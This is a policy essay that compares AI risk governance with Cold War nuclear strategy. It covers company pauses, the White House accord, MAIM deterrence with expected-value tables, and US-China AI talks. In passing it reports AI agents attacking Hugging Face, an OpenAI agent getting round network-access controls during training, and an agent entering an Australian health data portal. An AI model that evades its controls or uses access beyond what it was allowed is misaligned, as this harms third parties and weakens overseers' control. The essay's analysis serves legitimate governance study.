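Advice can also go to the companies, which have sometimes acted on it without being ordered to, but their promises are less reliable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Semafor and Transformer reported that it dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Keeping the pledge might have caused Anthropic to fall behind its competitors. Within the same week, the company lost a customer because it kept a limit on how its technology could be used.

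Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work anyway. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests of its models and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round the controls on its network access during training, and the company stopped most work in which its most capable models could use tools. It then shelved a new model that had not reliably stayed within its instructions. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

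These pauses are evidence against a strong form of the second premise, that companies never give up income for safety. A company can also stop faster than a government can legislate. But each pause followed trouble with the company's own systems or tests, the company alone decided how long it lasted, and its rivals had no obligation to pause too.

The obvious remedy is for competitors to agree to slow down together. Amodei called for this on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman publicly agreed. But antitrust law may stand in their way, because it forbids many agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Whatever their merits, a company considering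 a joint pause now has to take these suits into account. During the Cold War, no court could punish the United States for agreeing with the Soviet Union to build fewer missiles.

### The White House accord

Governments can make such coordination lawful, and in 2026 the American government encouraged it without requiring it. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials can examine frontier models before their release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that Anthropic was adding 150 organisations to the small group of partners it trusted with its Mythos model. In the 1950s, by contrast, no private company could decide for itself who had access to plutonium.

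On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack into other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
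- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text leaves open whether these steps should become law "over time". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, and Crowell & Moring note that President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments in 2023. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells such assessments, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). She has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable because each company hires its own auditor.

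The accord now has a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. It will be hard to tell whether any of this changes how they train models until the first audits.

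The more companies a commitment depends on, the less likely it is that all of them will keep it. If each of six companies had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a commitment, and their choices were independent, the chance that all six kept it would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Their choices are not independent, because each company watches what the others do. But where a single careless developer could cause the disaster, it is not enough for most companies to keep their promise, and the accord does not cover companies that did not sign it.

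### Chinese companies and their state

Every Chinese developer is in that group. Chinese companies answer to their government much more directly than American companies do to theirs, so it might seem that other countries could deal with Beijing alone, as they could not with Washington. A 2017 law obliges Chinese companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Since 2023 they have needed a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

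These cases show that Beijing can stop a company when it wants to, but not that it runs AI development as the Soviet government ran its bomb programme. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, grew out of a hedge fund and competes with Alibaba and others for customers and engineers. The interventions above concerned finance, political content and dependence on American chips, so they are weak evidence of whether Beijing would halt a profitable model because it might escape control. DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish the weights of many models, and Beijing cannot recall copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

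Klyman and Piliero suggest making governments more useful to address by holding each country responsible for what its AI companies do, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does for companies in space. This would not give governments ownership of anything, but it would give them a reason to acquire the powers they lack.

Because private companies own the technology, persuading a president does not guarantee that it will change, even in China, where the gap between the two is narrower. Most of the advisory role remains, because governments still buy models, control chip exports and write laws. Crowell & Moring note that Illinois now requires safety audits and that Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with several of the accord's provisions. An AI risk strategist has to persuade state legislators, company boards and procurement officials, each with power over part of the problem. That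 is slower than briefing a Defense Secretary, but Wohlstetter's ninety briefings suggest that the difference is smaller than people imagine.

### One owner or several

Some people who fear losing control of AI conclude that private ownership is the problem. A government that owned all frontier AI could slow down without losing customers, and it could require every laboratory to adopt the same precautions. It would still face foreign rivals, as the United States did when Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb, but it would have ended the race between domestic companies.

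Others see private control as a protection against the state. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel calls the Pentagon dispute a warning shot. He expects AI systems to make up 99 per cent of the workforce within 20 years, including soldiers and police. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. If AI systems replace them, the limits a supplier builds in may be among the few things left that could block an order.

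The nuclear record gives this worry some support. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the weapons, controlled most of the information about them and reassured people living downwind of the Nevada tests that they were in no danger. In 1954, when Oppenheimer's advice had become unwelcome, the commission revoked his security clearance, a decision the government did not annul until 2022. Under a state monopoly, strategists knew whom to advise, but the government could also decide which of them saw the evidence.

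A single owner would not necessarily use its power for caution, either. In the dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted fewer restrictions on the technology than the company did. On the day the accord was signed, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI's growth. An AI risk strategist who favours nationalisation has to consider what the current government would do with the models, as well as what an ideal government could do with them.

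But private refusal, like private restraint, is a weak safeguard, because when several companies can provide a capability, a government that wants it needs only one of them to agree. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems on the Friday that Anthropic's deadline ran out. Siegler notes that OpenAI quickly amended the contract after a public backlash, and that Altman admitted the deal had looked "sloppy". The backlash may have achieved something, but Anthropic's refusal could not keep the Pentagon from finding another supplier.

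A law would bind all the suppliers and the government at once. Amodei and Ben Thompson come close to agreeing on this. Amodei argued in his February statement that mass surveillance with AI is legal only because the law has not caught up, and gave the example that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant. Thompson shares this concern and wants new laws and stronger oversight. They disagree about who should decide until Congress acts.

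## Deterrence between states racing for AI

An American law on AI would not bind Chinese suppliers. No authority stands above the two governments, just as none stood above Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, when nuclear strategists relied on deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that a version of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already restrains the AI race. Critics object that nuclear deterrence relied on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before anyone has attacked. How much this difference matters depends on what made nuclear deterrence stable, to the extent that it was.

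### Why vulnerable forces invite attack

Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that two countries with hydrogen bombs might not deter each other, although many people in the mid-1950s assumed they automatically would. He counted only the bombs a country could still deliver after the enemy struck first. Its bombers would have to survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences and destroy their targets. If four-fifths of the remaining bombers succeeded at each of these five steps, only about a third of the original force would complete the mission.

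A large force could therefore still invite attack if it sat on a few airfields. In his study of bomber bases, Wohlstetter had found the American force in roughly this position, because the Air Force planned to fly from overseas bases that Soviet bombers could reach with little warning. He recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases only to refuel them.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling explained how fear alone could start a war. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It depends on the advantage of shooting first, and it would mostly disappear if each man knew he could still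 return fire after being hit.

Submarines and hardened silos gave the superpowers something close to an assured ability to retaliate in the 1960s. Even a small chance of retaliation can deter a first strike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attacker gains 50 if the strike disarms the victim and loses 1,000 if it does not. If *r* is the chance of retaliation, the attacker expects 50(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r*, which is negative once *r* is above 50/1,050, or about 5 per cent. A victim with five submarines at sea would easily exceed that threshold. Even if the attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one, at least one would escape 41 per cent of the time.

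The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles, so that cities stayed exposed while the retaliatory weapons stayed safe.

### What MAIM proposes

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from a government's fear that a rival close to building superintelligence would either control it and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any great power would disable the rival's project before either could happen, and that no government would dare to race ahead because all of them can foresee this.

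Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures that a government could take against a rival's AI project, beginning with espionage. Next, insiders or hackers could quietly corrupt the training data or the model's weights so that the finished system performs poorly, much as the Stuxnet computer worm secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, the government could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, fire missiles at it, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the owner could prevent this. They argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

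*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can exist without a treaty, but that governments have to maintain it. Each side should know what the other would do at each step, so that neither mistakes sabotage of an AI project for the start of a wider war. The paper recommends that governments build large data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, and agree not to fortify their AI projects, on the model of the ABM Treaty. They should also allow enough inspection to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service, perhaps by AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies. The standoff is meant to give governments a reason to accept verification, not to last for decades.

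The paper's boldest claim is that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI powers. But beside a diagram comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence, the three men write that both can describe the current situation "once MAIM is common knowledge", and it is not common knowledge yet. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly objects that MAIM works only if the people who matter already believe in it.

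The events of 2026 do not support the claim either. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after trouble with their own agents, and neither cited a fear of Chinese sabotage. On 22 November Wang, one of the paper's three authors and now Meta's chief AI officer, published a warning about losing control of superintelligence, in which he wrote that AI researchers would have to depart from the "default path" (summarised in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In 2025 he and his co-authors had expected the default to be a stalemate that postponed superintelligence. MAIM may yet describe what governments will do, but there is little public sign that it has restrained anyone so far.

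### How often sabotage has to work

A country that builds a threatening AI project risks mainly the project, rather than its cities as in a nuclear war, so a threat to sabotage it has to be much more reliable than a nuclear threat. This is deterrence by denial, which works only if the sabotage is nearly certain to succeed. Suppose the owner gains 100 if the project succeeds and loses 10 if a rival sabotages it. If *s* is the chance that sabotage works, the owner expects 100(1 − *s*) − 10*s*, and does better to give up only if *s* is above 100/110, or about 91 per cent.

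The saboteur could also threaten punishment. If successful sabotage led to a war that raised the owner's loss from 10 to 1,000, the chance of success needed to deter the owner would fall to 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. But the saboteur would have to fight the same war. Kissinger's doubt about all-out nuclear threats applies more strongly here, because a country that retaliates after a nuclear attack is already at war, while a saboteur would have to choose war during peacetime over something its rival had not finished building.

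Threats can also work by creating a risk of war without making war certain, which Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose that every attempt at sabotage, whether or not it works, carries some risk of a war in which each side loses 1,000. The table shows how often sabotage has to work to deter the owner, and how often it has to work for the saboteur to gain by attempting it. The second figure depends on how much the saboteur would lose if the project succeeded.

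| Risk of war from each attempt | Deters the owner if it works more than | Worth attempting if it works more than (saboteur would lose 100) | Worth attempting if it works more than (saboteur would lose 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 73% | 20% | 2% |
| 5% | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 9% | 9% | 90% | 9% |

If the saboteur stands to lose 100, a 5 per cent risk of war suits it best of the four risk levels. Sabotage that works slightly more than half the time is then both worth attempting and enough of a threat to deter the owner. At a 9 per cent risk, the owner would give way to the threat of even quite unreliable sabotage if it believed the saboteur would act. It has little reason to believe this, because the saboteur would gain only if sabotage almost always worked.

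In the last column, a government expects to lose 1,000, which stands for its survival. It will accept a 9 per cent risk of war even for sabotage that works only one time in ten. MAIM is therefore far stronger if China's leaders believe their government would not survive coming second. Hendrycks and colleagues assume they believe this, and much of the criticism is about whether that assumption is justified.

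### Would China attack, and would America give way?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits the argument into three claims, assuming for simplicity that the United States is ahead. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. The second is that China will sabotage American projects if it expects this, and the third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months.

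These probabilities are one person's judgements. Raising each by ten points would change the result to 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would change it to 15 per cent. The claims also affect one another, as Delaney recognises, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

His reasons are more useful than the figures. He draws on critics at RAND, IAPS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the danger from superintelligence, and on a later defence by Hendrycks and Khoja. Chinese intelligence will probably follow American AI closely, but many influential people in China doubt that language models will ever lead to superintelligence, so China could see each advance and still misjudge where it was leading. Chinese leaders might also prefer to steal a finished model and catch up, although they have fewer chips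 to run it on. The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about supremacy in AI, but politicians may not want to appear to have given in.

Showing that MAIM is likely to arise does not settle whether it is desirable. Delaney compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does nothing to stop. Someone who thinks a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly escape control may accept some risk of war to gain more time, but someone who fears nuclear winter more will not.

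### Seeing how far a rival has got

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Five days later, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust, which allowed Truman to announce the test on 23 September. Rehman's Modern War Institute essay contrasts this episode with advances in AI, which leave no comparable trace in the air.

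Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on spies, and they write that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to get inside most AI companies. Even if so, a spy who reads everything at a company learns at most what the company knows. OpenAI needed more than three weeks to settle Astra's cyber rating. A Chinese agency reading the same test results would have had the same doubts while using those results to decide whether to commit sabotage.

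The threshold for a response is also unclear, because AI research becomes automated gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is a single event. Delaney notes that the United States could enlarge its training runs in steps so small that none seemed worth a crisis. But he points out that NATO has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before it is shot down, and the uncertainty still discourages Russian pilots. He adds that China could show its limits by starting with minor cyberattacks, which would leave time to negotiate before anyone used missiles.

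The reply about aircraft is weaker than it seems, because NATO's radar can at least detect a plane crossing a border. Uncertainty about how a government will respond can deter, but with AI the government may also be unsure what it is responding to. The reply about gradual escalation is better, though secrecy weakens it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks partly because training is so unpredictable that sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. An owner who blames a failed training run on bad luck learns nothing about China's limits and will try again.

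Closer inspection would help with all of these problems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a regime of sabotage threats is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and reliably disrupt it, and notes that governments can improve both abilities. Large data centres are easy to find, and a government could ask to inspect them. But MAIM's original attraction was that it needed no lengthy negotiations, and a regime that depends on inspection loses some of that advantage.

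### Delay and the closing window

Successful sabotage mainly delays a project. Stuxnet put about a thousand Iranian centrifuges out of action, and Iran replaced them. Suppose each attack on an AI project has a 90 per cent chance of working, and each success delays the project by six months. Holding it back for five years would take ten successful attacks, and the chance that the first ten all worked would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Meanwhile, the owner would be learning how to defend itself.

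Defenders of MAIM can accept this, since they want the delay to last only until verification is arranged. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it probably wouldn't last even that long, because better chips and algorithms would keep making dangerous systems easier to build. A long standoff also has dangers. Governments would want AI systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed its rivals, and training for this might make the systems more inclined to seek power.

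The timing of an attack is a more serious problem. A country that is falling behind can do the most damage while its rival's data centres are still exposed and the rival's AI can't yet help defend them, so it has a reason to strike early, on weak evidence. The leader can foresee this and may hurry to protect its project, which leaves the other country even less time to strike. As in Schelling's burglar example, each side's expectations about the other push it to act sooner. The country that is behind also faces worsening odds if it waits, as the humans did in the earlier worked example, which led them to attack a growing AI.

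The United States could promise not to use superintelligence against the Chinese government, which could help if China believed it. But it is hard to see what would make the United States keep that promise once nobody could resist it. Delaney mentions the unusual possibility of training American models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor that lacks the same limit. China would have to be able to verify this, and the United States may not want to restrict itself in this way.

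Hendrycks and colleagues compare an agreement not to fortify AI projects with the ABM Treaty. The treaty left cities vulnerable, but the weapons that threatened them were protected on submarines, so neither side had to hurry to use them. MAIM would leave data centres vulnerable in the same way, but the means of sabotaging them are often fragile, and so badly protected by Wohlstetter's standard. For example, a hidden flaw in a rival's software stops being useful when someone repairs it, so a government that has found one has a reason to use it soon.

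Missiles last longer than software flaws, but using them against a nuclear power is far more dangerous, so anyone who wants MAIM to work has to favour keeping data centres easy to hack. Delaney lists this among the policies that follow, along with avoiding the highest level of computer security. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want tight security to keep model weights from terrorists. These aims conflict because a flaw that lets in a Chinese saboteur may also let in a criminal.

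### Near misses and proposals for preventive war

Nuclear deterrence was less orderly than the contrast with MAIM suggests. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By later accounts, the captain, who was out of contact with Moscow, wanted to ready the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, helped talk him out of it. The same day, an American spy plane strayed over Siberia. Kennedy remarked that there is always someone who doesn't get the word, and *Against racing to AGI* applies his remark to AI.

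On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Six weeks later a NATO exercise alarmed some Soviet commanders, although historians disagree about how dangerous that was.

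By 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union both had forces that could survive a first strike. Those forces gave leaders less reason to act on a warning, but they could not prevent false warnings or stop a frightened officer from using a weapon he already controlled. Nuclear deterrence can therefore involve ambiguous signs, as can Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), but the two differ in how long the doubt lasts. The five missiles reported to Petrov would either arrive or fail to arrive within half an hour. Doubt about an AI project might last for months, which gives a state time to ask questions but also gives its rival time to finish.

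AI can also produce false alarms. According to 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, CNN reported in September 2026 that the American military had prepared to board a merchant ship on the high seas because an intelligence report described nuclear material on board. Just before the operation, an officer looked again and found that an analyst had written the report with a chatbot's help, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The case resembles Petrov's in that one person's second look stopped the false alarm.

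MAIM also needs governments that are willing to attack a rival's project to prevent a future danger. As precedents, Hendrycks and colleagues cite American planning in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who they say proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. It is more accurate to say that in the late 1940s Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy, and that he was ready to see the threat carried out.

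Neither plan went ahead. When the head of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter in 1950 that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week, the Air Force suspended him. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow raised China's programme with Khrushchev, who showed no interest. Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its bomb the next month. American leaders thus let two hostile powers develop the bomb, even though they had far less reason to fear retaliation beforehand than afterwards.

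Governments have attacked weaker countries' nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Stuxnet damaged Iran's enrichment plant. Neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. These cases support the lower steps of MAIM's ladder, where sabotage is quiet and deniable, but they are no precedent for missile strikes between nuclear powers. If anything, they suggest that Delaney's 60 per cent estimate for Chinese sabotage is on the high side, unless cyberattacks alone can cause a six-month delay.

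### A monopoly against a nuclear-armed rival

Ferguson's comparison of the American lead in AI with the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is also relevant to preventive action. The United States had only about ten bombs at the end of 1946, and its monopoly didn't stop Stalin from blockading Berlin in 1948. He also refused the Baruch Plan while his own scientists worked to catch up. The precedent suggests that a state with a temporary lead may fail to get either obedience or an agreement from its rivals.

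Ferguson hopes that China will be more willing than Stalin was to negotiate while behind. Events since September 2026 support him a little, because China has agreed to regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents, but it has accepted no limit on its own AI development. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, attributes this to China being close enough to believe that it can catch up. The same was true of the Soviet Union in 1946.

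The largest difference from the 1940s is that China, the country behind in AI, already has nuclear weapons and could destroy an American city. Stalin could only threaten Western Europe with his army. If China's arsenal still works after the United States builds superintelligence, it will limit what the United States can do with its lead, and China will have less reason to attack data centres to stop superintelligence from being built.

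Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI might remove this protection. It could make the oceans "transparent", exposing submarines, or find every mobile missile launcher, or control a defence that stopped the few missiles left after a first strike. It could also confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions. They argue that even without these capabilities, a country might use AI to cripple a rival's infrastructure while leaving its nuclear weapons untouched.

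Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. Delaney gives reasons for a similar view. A government can disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks. An attempt to disable every launcher at once, for instance with tiny drones, would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads might survive.

In the earlier example, an attacker would need about a 99 per cent chance of finding each of the five submarines to bring the risk of retaliation below 5 per cent. If lasting dominance were worth 500 to the attacker instead of 50, it would accept a risk of up to 33 per cent, and a 92 per cent chance of finding each submarine would be enough. A leader who expected to gain lasting dominance might therefore attack with worse odds, so the danger does not depend only on improbable technology.

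The dispute matters for MAIM because it affects whether China's threat of sabotage is believable. If existing arsenals will keep working, China has no need to risk war over an American data centre. If they will soon stop working, it has a strong reason to act, but must do so while its own weapons still deter an American response. The threat is therefore most believable when the situation is most dangerous, because China has little time left to act.

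### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In response to the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, which opened that August. It became famous as the "red telephone", although it was a coded teleprinter link. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, has talked about creating something similar between the United States and China.

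The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in September 2026, when the two governments held an AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue.

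Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he wanted the two countries to exchange good practice in testing models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen around the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. Back in Washington on the 20th, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

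This would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, but VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes it. Nobody has defined what counts as a major operation, or what it means for a human to be involved when an officer has only seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. The meeting didn't ease the competition. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in the same week the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

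The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead, but Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

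The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society said he understood it was already working, but on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who staffs it, what counts as an incident or what should follow an alert. The researcher Christopher LaRoche worries that American agents could accidentally break into Chinese infrastructure in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that nobody had ordered the break-in. MAIM would make this harder because each government would expect the other to launch cyberattacks and disguise them as faults.

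The channel also depends on companies telling their governments about incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health data portal. OpenAI didn't notice until August, and it told Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to report for about two months.
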